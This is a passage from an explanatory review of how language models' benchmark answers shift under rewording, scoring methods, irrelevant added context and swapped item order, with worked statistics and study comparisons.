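The first bracket is the variance of the $p_i$, which measures how much questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. It is zero if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The prompt share, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score, is the second bracket divided by the total.

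Suppose a model answers three questions in four versions each:

| Question | Versions right | $p_i$ | $(p_i - \bar p)^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The total is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, of which 0.167 comes from differences between questions and 0.083 from differences between versions. The prompt share is therefore one third, all of it due to question B.

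In *Brittlebench*, the prompt share was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance variation between runs counts as an effect of the prompt. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. With four versions and one run of each, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ would be about $0.25 \times 3/4 = 0.19$ out of a total of 0.25. The prompt share would then be 75%, even though the wording has no effect.

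Running each version several times fixes this. The tester can then separate three kinds of variation: between questions, between versions of a question after averaging over runs, and between runs of the same version. With only a few runs, the measured variation between versions would still include some chance variation, which the tester would have to estimate and subtract.

The prompt share is also a poor measure of how often answers change. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right under every wording and the other five right under half the wordings has a prompt share of 51%. A weaker model that always gets 50 right, always gets 40 wrong and gets the other ten right under half the wordings has a prompt share of only 10%, although twice as many of its answers depend on the wording. A model that is nearly always right has so little total variation that a few unstable questions account for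 most of it. On two tests, MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variation came from the edits. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for this, which is that models have reached similar levels of competence on those tests.

### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions, and scored the results in two ways.

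Log-likelihood scoring is the traditional method for multiple-choice questions. Rather than reading a written answer, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options as continuations of the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. If the model would have begun its reply with "The correct answer is", it may give all the options low probabilities, and their order can then be a poor guide to what it would have answered. For open questions, the traditional method extracts an answer with fixed rules and compares it with the key. Instead of using either method, Hua and colleagues let the model write its answer and asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether it matched the key.

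On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates was 28 percentage points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 with the model as judge. With the judge, the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test where the scoring rules accepted equivalent formulas, the rules and the judge both gave stable results, so a judge isn't essential as long as the rules accept a correct answer in any reasonable form.

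Later work supports the criticism of log-likelihood scoring. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability. This raised accuracy on an easier set of science questions by about 8 to 14 points, depending on the size of the model. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points, though neither change affected the models' knowledge of science.

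However, Hua and colleagues still found some sensitivity when human annotators marked the answers. For each benchmark, the annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked in all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right in some templates and wrong in others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, this figure was 48%.

These findings fit together because gains and losses cancel out in an average. On ARC-Challenge, correctness varied for 14% of the questions in the human check. Suppose that 140 out of 1,000 questions are effectively coin tosses under each template, and the model always gets the same result on the rest. The standard deviation of its accuracy will be

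$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.25}}{1000} = 0.006$$

This is close to what Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2. Even when the average is steady across templates, the answers to one question in seven can depend on the template. Someone who asks a single question therefore risks getting an answer that would change with a different template.

The 27% figure counts a question as varying if even one of its 12 answers differs from the rest. If each answer had a 2.6% chance of differing, about 27% of questions would vary. Hua and colleagues also didn't repeat identical prompts, so an unknown part of the 27% is chance variation. Gemma-2, the model in the GPQA check, is small enough that many of its answers there may have been close to guesses. The objection succeeds against the huge swings in average accuracy, but it does not show that individual answers are stable.

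Hua and colleagues and *Brittlebench* both found that rewording has little effect on the average accuracy of most models, although Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and *Brittlebench* reworded the questions. Their results differ for OpenAI's models. In Hua and colleagues' study, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of less than one point across templates, while in *Brittlebench* GPT-5 lost about five points under every kind of paraphrase. The studies don't directly conflict on typos, because Hua and colleagues' templates contained none.

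Scoring might explain part of the remaining gap. *Brittlebench* scores the model's written answer rather than log-likelihoods, but it counts only text inside a marked answer field, so a correct answer elsewhere in the reply would not count. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33% without edits and 11% with added quotation marks. Random guessing among four options would have scored 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of the answers.

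Unreadable answers can't explain the whole drop in scores. When Romanou and colleagues studied step-by-step reasoning in Claude, they excluded questions whose answers the program couldn't extract, and the three word-level edits still lowered scores by 2.79 points. The same edits lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but the two analyses weight the tests differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to scoring. Heavy typos and stray spaces do make Claude Opus 4.5 somewhat less accurate. For GPT-5, the obvious next step would be to rescore the stored answers with a judge.

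### When a rewording changes the form of the answer

Rewording a request can also change the form of a model's reply without changing its judgement. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models 150 requests, each in its original form and five rewritten versions, at temperature 0. When the rewritten requests asked for only a label or a single choice, only about 22% of replies contained the correct label anywhere in the text. The rest were often conversational prose.

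This is harder to handle than a misplaced answer, because a looser search for the label would not find it. A judge might still work out that a reply such as "the reviewer loved the film" means "positive". But the 22% does not show how many of the other replies were wrong and how many were right in different words. If a rewrite made the request for only a label less prominent, a conversational reply may have been reasonable.

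Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured changes in a model's answers separately from failures to follow the required format. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to return the result in JSON, a strict data format that software can read, along with phrases copied from the item. They wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. With the original instructions, 50.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's outputs met every requirement. With one of the rewordings, only 0.7% did, yet the model chose the same category for 94% of the items. In a typical failure, it listed the copied phrases without the brackets that JSON requires.

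The repeated runs rule out chance as the explanation. Across three runs with the original instructions, 91% of the items had outputs that were either valid in all three or invalid in all three. The effect also depended on the model. Mistral 7B's share of valid outputs stayed between 41% and 44% under all four versions.

Whether such a failure is an artefact of scoring depends on who or what will use the output. A person could still read the category if the brackets were missing, but a program that expects JSON would stop. A tester should therefore report separately whether the answer is correct and whether it is usable.

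Large models also make format errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics olympiad problems, simple repairs to the layout of the answers raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Exact matching can also reject correct answers when the answer is a phrase. The scoring program for *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, at first rejected "the entire limb" because the key had an underscore between the words and no "the".

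Lenient scoring can also cause problems. In an early trial for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a program that searched free text for an option letter once returned "W", which wasn't an option. The benchmark later used strict scoring when a model followed the required format and lenient scoring when it didn't, which gave an advantage to models that didn't follow the format. It now publishes both strict and lenient scores, along with the share of replies the program could read. Anyone testing prompt edits needs that share for each version, because measured accuracy could fall if the program can read fewer replies.

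When a model judges the answers, the wording of its instructions can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judges' instructions while keeping the meaning very close. Agreement between the verdicts ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's instructions should therefore stay fixed while the question changes, and nothing in the judge's input should reveal which version of the question it is marking.

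A sensible compromise is to score clear answers by rule and use model judges for the rest. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) does this for multiple-choice and true/false questions, using a majority vote of three model judges when the rules can't identify a clear answer. On 200 replies that people had also marked, this procedure matched the human marks 95% of the time. The 5% error rate is larger than most of the paraphrase effects in *Brittlebench*. Errors will do little harm if they are equally common for all versions of a prompt, but if the judge accepts wrong answers more often for one version than another, the errors can create or hide a difference between versions. The human check should therefore include enough replies to the original prompt and to each kind of edit to compare their error rates.

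## Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

Besides the question, a prompt usually contains earlier conversation, search results or files, and much of that may be irrelevant. To find out whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers, a tester can add text that has no bearing on the correct answer and compare the results with repeated runs of the question alone.

This kind of test became popular after Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, made several versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems by adding one irrelevant sentence, different in each version. One problem gives the ages of Jessica and Claire and asks how old Jessica is now, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, fell from 95% to 72% when it worked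 step by step. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems.

Part of that fall is probably an artefact of how Shi and colleagues chose their problems. They picked ones that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so some of the original successes were lucky, and almost any change to the prompt would have turned a few of them into failures.

Newer models often do better on such problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to 100 problems from the same collection and gave more weight in scoring to the most heavily altered ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the plain problems and 96.6% on the altered ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 94.3% to 94.7%. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89.3% to 68.3%, but the score of the weaker Phi-4-mini did not fall, so general ability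 doesn't explain which models lose accuracy.

These are all averages, which can hide changes to individual answers, as they did with rewording.

### Ten thousand tokens of pseudo-words

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested for such hidden changes with meaningless text. They generated a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "nwz" and "cfkywa", leaving out any that are common in English. They built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each from this vocabulary, then gave the model one context as a separate message, followed by the question.

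The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), 500 from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), 500 from SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and 190 from GPQA. Eight models answered each question at temperature 1, 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts. Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off or, where a model didn't allow that, set it to the lowest level. GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers.

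This design is expensive. It requires 67,600 answers per model, and half of those prompts begin with 10,000 tokens of nonsense.

### Measuring changes that cancel out

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with context $j$. For $M$ contexts, the change on question $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

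Zhang and colleagues summarize these changes over all $N$ questions in three ways. The average change is the ordinary mean of the $\Delta_i$. Instability is the mean of their sizes, ignoring the sign:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the worst-affected 10% of questions. If $m$ is a tenth of $N$, rounded up, and $T$ is the set of the $m$ questions with the lowest $\Delta_i$, then

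$$\mathcal{W} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in T} \Delta_i$$

Suppose a test has only two questions:

| Question | Right without added text | Right with added text | Change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | +40 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 50% | −40 | 40 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 | 40 |

The average change is zero, but instability is 40 points. The worst tenth of two questions rounds up to one question, so worst-tail degradation is also 40 points, the fall on question B. Someone who relied on this model for question B would notice a serious decline even though average accuracy is unchanged.

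Instability can still miss changes that cancel out, because $\Delta_i$ is an average over the ten contexts and instability uses only the size of that average. If five contexts raised a question's accuracy by 40 points and the other five lowered it by 40, that question would add nothing to instability.

### Subtracting what chance would produce

Both measures come out above zero even if the added text has no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either condition, its accuracy in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Instability ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out. Worst-tail degradation is inflated even more because it uses only the questions with the biggest measured falls, including falls that happened by chance.

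Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, which reuses only the runs without added text:

1. For each question, take the 20 marks (right or wrong) from those runs.
2. Draw 20 marks from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. These stand in for the runs without added text.
3. Draw another 20 from the same marks in the same way, two for each of the ten contexts. These stand in for the runs with added text.
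4. Calculate the change on every question, then the instability and worst-tail degradation of the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times and average the results. Subtract these averages from the measures found in the real experiment.

Suppose a model got a question right in 14 of 20 runs. If we draw 20 results from those runs at random, with replacement, and then do it again, the first draw might contain 15 correct answers and the second 12, an apparent fall of 15 points that is due only to chance. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's measured worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points. The bootstrap estimate of the part due to chance was 10.6 points, which leaves 10.0.

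The correction probably subtracts too much. When a question's accuracy really falls by 40 points, sampling errors make the measured fall larger in some experiments and smaller in others, so they barely affect the average measured fall. But the bootstrap subtracts a floor calculated as if no question's accuracy had changed.

A separate check supports this. Zhang and colleagues split the runs in half, used one half to choose the worst tenth of questions and measured the fall on the other half. This keeps bad luck in the first half from inflating the measured fall. The method gave higher figures than the bootstrap in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Even these figures may be low, because half the runs aren't enough to identify the worst tenth exactly.

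### Level averages and unstable answers

GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. The corrected results for all eight models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points apart from the first column, were:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
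| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The average change is correct answers gained minus correct answers lost, and instability is the sum of the two. GPT-4.1's average didn't change, so its gains and losses were about equal, at roughly 11 each per 500 questions.

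The highest instability, 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the highest worst-tail degradation, 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3, were both on GPQA. The degradation figure is imprecise because it comes from only 19 questions, a tenth of the GPQA set. The effect was sometimes visible in the averages too. Gemini's average on GPQA rose by 8.5 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average on SimpleQA fell by 5.9 points.

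A low score on these measures can also mean that a model's accuracy was low to begin with. GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation on Humanity's Last Exam was only 5.4 points, but its baseline accuracy was just 3.8%.

Adding pseudo-words changed GPT-5.4's answers even to some basic questions. Without them, it correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but with them it named Napoli. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it first picked Z, which isn't a vowel, but correctly picked E when the pseudo-words were added.

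### Which questions change

The irrelevant text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged 0.00. Zhang and colleagues also listed the 50 questions on which each model's performance dropped most. Two models' lists typically shared about 8 questions, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

Noisy measurements could hide a real correlation between models, so they checked whether each model's changes were consistent across its own runs. When they randomly split a model's runs into two halves, the changes measured on each half had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. This is good evidence that the effect is real, since chance differences would not recur in the other half. The measurements were also precise enough to detect similarities between models if there had been any. A tester therefore can't assume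 that the questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another.

The model's uncertainty before text was added is a more promising predictor. Zhang and colleagues measured it as $s_{i0}(1-s_{i0})$, which is highest when the model is right half the time. Measured accuracy varies more between sets of runs when the model is uncertain, so chance alone would have created a link like the strong correlation that first appeared between this measure and the size of the change.

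To remove it, they estimated uncertainty from one group of runs and the change from others. They also estimated the squared change by multiplying two independent estimates of the change. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so their product is correct on average, whereas the square of a single estimate would be too large on average. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change fell to 0.21. With so few runs per question, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43, so the relationship is stronger than 0.21 suggests. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to the direction of the change. Knowing whether other models considered the question ambiguous did not help predict the change either.

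In the Canberra example, the same shift in scores moved a nearly tied question by 5 points and a lopsided one by 1. This alone could make uncertain questions change more. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, a scale on which the two shifts are the same size, and again found a correlation of 0.21. When they simulated an equal shift on every question, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. The pseudo-words seem to have shifted the underlying scores more on questions where the model was already unsure.

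Repeating the plain question is therefore an easy way to find answers that are more likely to change, but it misses many of them. How well it works may also depend on the kind of edit. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) used models' uncertainty about questions on medical images to predict which correct answers would flip when the answer options were edited, such as by adding "none of the above". This worked better for some models and edits than for others.

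### Kind of text, length and reasoning

Other kinds of text have this effect too. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The conversation caused the most instability, perhaps because it looks most like the task. Pseudo-words caused the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA. Different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

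Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. Longer contexts generally did more damage, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. Context length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. This low correlation helps to rule out the possibility that the changes came from having an extra message, which the plain prompts lacked, regardless of what it contained. If they had, short and long contexts should have affected the same questions.

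Letting the model reason helped a lot. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and used about 130 reasoning tokens per answer. When GPT-4.1 had to think step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, which makes sense, since thinking longer can't supply a fact the model fails to recall. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The main results therefore apply to models answering quickly and overstate the risk for anyone using the same models with reasoning on.

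However, irrelevant text can also shorten the reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. All five models they tested produced shorter reasoning, by 14% to 66%. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% with or without the extracts, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In closer tests on olympiad mathematics, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. The models mentioned the plays only to dismiss them, and most of the missing reasoning was the checking that a model normally does after its first candidate answer.

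### Text that looks relevant

A model can mistake a plausible distractor for evidence because, unlike meaningless text, it contains names, numbers or claims that could belong in an answer. In Shi and colleagues' test, Codex solved 81% of problems when the added sentence was off-topic and 63% when it was on-topic. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, found that the most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to those in the question. Distractors lowered even reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points.

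In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of adding random and plausible text to questions from 11 datasets, covering search, reasoning, social bias and software tool use. They added random documents, random conversations, or "hard negatives", which are on a similar subject to the question but don't help to answer it. For most datasets, a language model wrote the hard negatives, and a check then removed any that changed or revealed the answer.

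The largest reported fall, 80%, was for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It is a relative fall in the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single very low score can drag down. The model's score on one tool-use test dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell by about 45%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average score was 80.2 without added text, 74.2 with random documents, 67.3 with random conversations and 57.0 with hard negatives. Most of the last drop, from 67.3 to 57.0, came from a few datasets. The model's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where it has to combine facts from several news articles, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Picking out the right articles is a large part of the MultihopRAG task, so adding similar ones makes the task itself harder.

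Islam, Ameen and Hamid got a much more reassuring result in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026). They gave 16 open models a chain of four "if X then Y" rules, mixed with up to 128 rules about unrelated items, and asked whether the end of the chain was true. Several models, including gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.2, still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules. The worst model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

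The correct answer in this test was always "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would also have scored 100%. Mistral Small may have done this, because it scored close to zero when Islam and colleagues added a contradiction and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing, because the model answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of those cases. But each condition had only 20 prompts, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

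### Why the results differ so much

Three of the studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Added text | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pseudo-words | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Shakespeare | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | Random documents | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Random conversations | 78.2 | 65.9 |
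| Lee and colleagues | Hard negatives | 78.2 | 73.2 |

Shakespeare and random conversations did more harm here than the hard negatives, so plausibility can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning probably accounts for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest level, so the added text had little of it to cut short. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank by two thirds with the added text, and its score fell below the 63.4% it achieved with minimal reasoning and no added text.

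The scoring also differs. For datasets without their own scoring rule, Lee and colleagues gave credit if any of eight answers was correct, which can hide a drop in how often a single answer is correct. They did not estimate a noise floor, so the smaller differences in their rows of the table may be partly due to chance.

The effect of unrelated text also depends on how difficult the question is. A model may be almost certain of each step in a four-rule chain, whereas many models are close to a tie between answers on GPQA questions. The logic test also labelled its items randomly, and the unrelated rules used none of the chain's labels, so the two were hard to confuse. An equally long list of rules about the same items would be a much harder test.

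Which text to add depends on the purpose of the test. Pseudo-words are suitable for testing whether a model's answers are stable at all, because nobody can argue that they contain evidence. Old conversations or retrieved documents are better for predicting how a chatbot or search tool will behave, but someone has to check that they are irrelevant. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoid much of that checking by generating each mathematics problem from a graph of the quantities and their relationships. The graph shows which facts the answer depends on, so they can add distractors that aren't among them.

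## Reversing the order: similarity judgements and evidence

A tester can also swap two items in a prompt without adding or removing anything. Similarity judgements make a good first test because the tester can check whether a model rates A and B the same as B and A without an answer key. It also seems that order shouldn't affect similarity, since many theories treat similarity as a kind of distance, and the distance between North Korea and China is the same in either direction.

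People don't always treat similarity as symmetric. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) pointed out that "a is like b" has a direction, and that speakers usually put the more prominent or more typical thing second. They say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely the reverse. People also rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

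### The contrast model

Tversky's contrast model treats each thing as a set of features instead of a point on a map. If $A$ is the set of features of $a$ and $B$ is the set of features of $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features that $a$ and $b$ share, the second those that only $a$ has, and the third those that only $b$ has. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. When people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they seem to pay more attention to $a$, which makes $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.

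Suppose that all features count equally and that North Korea and China share 6 of them. North Korea has 2 that China lacks, and China has 8 that North Korea lacks. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the two similarities are

$$S(\text{North Korea, China}) = 6 - 0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 8 = 2.8$$

$$S(\text{China, North Korea}) = 6 - 0.8 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 2 = -0.8$$

The negative number is harmless, because zero has no special meaning on this scale. Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the gap comes from:

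$$S(a,b) - S(b,a) = (\alpha - \beta)\,[f(B - A) - f(A - B)]$$

Here the gap is $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$. It disappears if the two things have equally prominent features of their own, or if the question directs equal attention to both. The model therefore predicts that swapping the countries changes the answer to "How similar is China to North Korea?" but not to "How similar are China and North Korea to each other?"

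### How strong the effect is in people

Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity* (1978), had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20. Both groups saw the same pairs, but with the countries in each pair reversed. Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the more prominent country came second. The gap was about 1.1 points for China and North Korea, but a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, were rated higher when the more prominent country came first.

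Other psychologists have had trouble finding the effect. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, found no reliable asymmetry in the ratings from two experiments with animals, countries and everyday objects, which included five of the original country pairs. An asymmetry appeared only in a third experiment, where the same people rated both orders back to back, and it was small, with averages of 4.22 and 3.97 on a nine-point scale.

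The effect can be much larger when people compare relationships. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, asked people how similar the relationship between "angry" and "smile" is to the one between "exhausted" and "run". The average rating was 4.76 out of 7 in that order and 2.36 in the reverse order. Someone who reads the angry pair first may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, just as an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Someone who reads the exhausted pair first may think that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry.

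Chen and colleagues tested 500 such comparisons, and order made a statistically significant difference in 77. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 25 significant results, so the excess is good evidence that order mattered for some comparisons.

### The country test on language models

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, appear to have been the first to give the country test to language models. They used Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs and eight models: Mistral 7B, five Llama models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model rated every pair in both orders, in separate prompts, on a scale from 0 to 20. The researchers repeated this at four temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and with three wordings:

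- "assess the degree to which A is similar to B"
- "is A similar to B?"
- "how similar are A and B?"

That makes $8 \times 4 \times 3 = 96$ settings. As a control, they also put both orders into a single prompt, expecting a model to notice that it was answering the same question twice. A setting counted as human-like if the ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first when the two orders were in separate prompts, but did not differ significantly when both were in the same prompt.

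Uprety and colleagues' text says that nine of the 96 settings met both criteria, but their table lists only eight. Either count is close to what chance would produce. If order had no effect in any setting, about $96 \times 0.05 = 4.8$ would pass the first criterion, and most of those would probably pass the second. If the settings were also independent, eight or more would pass the first criterion 11% of the time, and nine or more 5% of the time. They aren't independent, because the same models rated the same countries in all of them, and this makes a large number of false positives more likely.

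The individual results are weak too. The eight $p$-values run from 0.017 to 0.046, whereas a strict correction for 96 tests would require a $p$-value below about 0.0005. Uprety and colleagues single out GPT-4 as matching people, but only one of its 12 settings appears in the table. With 12 independent tests and no real effect, there is a 46% chance of at least one significant result. Three of the eight settings used the "how similar are A and B?" wording, for which the contrast model predicts no asymmetry. Uprety and colleagues report no repeated runs, so at the higher temperatures some of the differences between orders may be sampling noise.

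For the control, Uprety and colleagues assumed that people who saw both orders together would rate them equally, but in Aguilar and Medin's experiments the ratings differed only when people saw both together. Also, a model that gives the same number twice in one reply may have copied its first answer.

Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models largely showed no significant asymmetry, which is the safest reading. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the country test on newer models. A good one would take only 2,100 short prompts per model and wording, enough to run 21 pairs in two orders 50 times each.

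### Whether a model should copy the asymmetry

If a model did reproduce the human pattern, whether that was a success would depend on what the model was used for. A researcher using a model to stand in for survey respondents would want the pattern. Uprety and colleagues say it would be harmful in online shopping, where an assistant might give two customers different answers about whether two phones are similar because each named a different phone first. They also suggest that human-like order effects might be preferable in dating or mental health support, but they don't explain how a user would benefit. A counsellor may need to understand why a client compares two people in a certain direction, but doesn't need to share that tendency to recognise it in the client.

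The shopping case is less clear because swapping the order can change what a question means. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Likewise, a customer who asks whether a cheap phone is similar to an expensive one may want to know if the cheap phone could replace the expensive one. The answer may be no, even if the expensive phone does everything the cheap one does.

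Swapping A and B in a question of the form "Is A similar to B?" can therefore change its meaning, and a small difference between the two ratings is not clearly an error. (Tversky meant the contrast model to describe how people judge similarity, not to prescribe how they should.) A difference is much harder to justify when the question is "How similar are A and B to each other?" Even when the question is directional, the facts in the answer, such as which features each phone lacks, should stay the same.

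### Agreement with people's ratings

Similarity ratings can also show whether a model groups concepts the way people do. Ku and colleagues recommend them for studying how a model represents concepts, and the ratings work even when a company keeps the model's internal workings secret. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of pairs from GPT models to predict how people judge sensory experiences.

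Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, avoided numerical scales, which different people use differently. They used 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had decided which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. They then tested 32 small and medium-sized open models by comparing the lists of numbers that represent the words inside each model. They also put the question directly to the models that could follow instructions.

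When asked directly, the largest models did as well as the average person. Gemma2-9B agreed with the majority 83% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 82%. Llama-3.2-1B managed 48% and Qwen-2.5-0.5B 44%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the internal numbers of both small models matched people's judgements about 80% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Linhardt and colleagues report whichever layer matched best. Even so, a small model's poor answers about similarity evidently don't show that it lacks the information.

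Internal comparisons of this kind can't replace a swap test, though. Linhardt and colleagues measured the angle between two lists of numbers, which is the same in both directions, as Chen and colleagues note of the same measure. It therefore can't reveal any asymmetry in the model's answers.

Reversing the order can show whether a model distinguishes two sentences when the swap changes the meaning. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared sentences in which two participants exchanged roles, as when the chaser becomes the chased. In the models' internal representations, sentences with the same grammar and opposite meanings were more similar than sentences with the same meaning and different grammar. People instead rated the sentences with the same meaning as more similar. If a model's answers never change after a swap, it may be reliable, or it may be failing to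 distinguish who did what.

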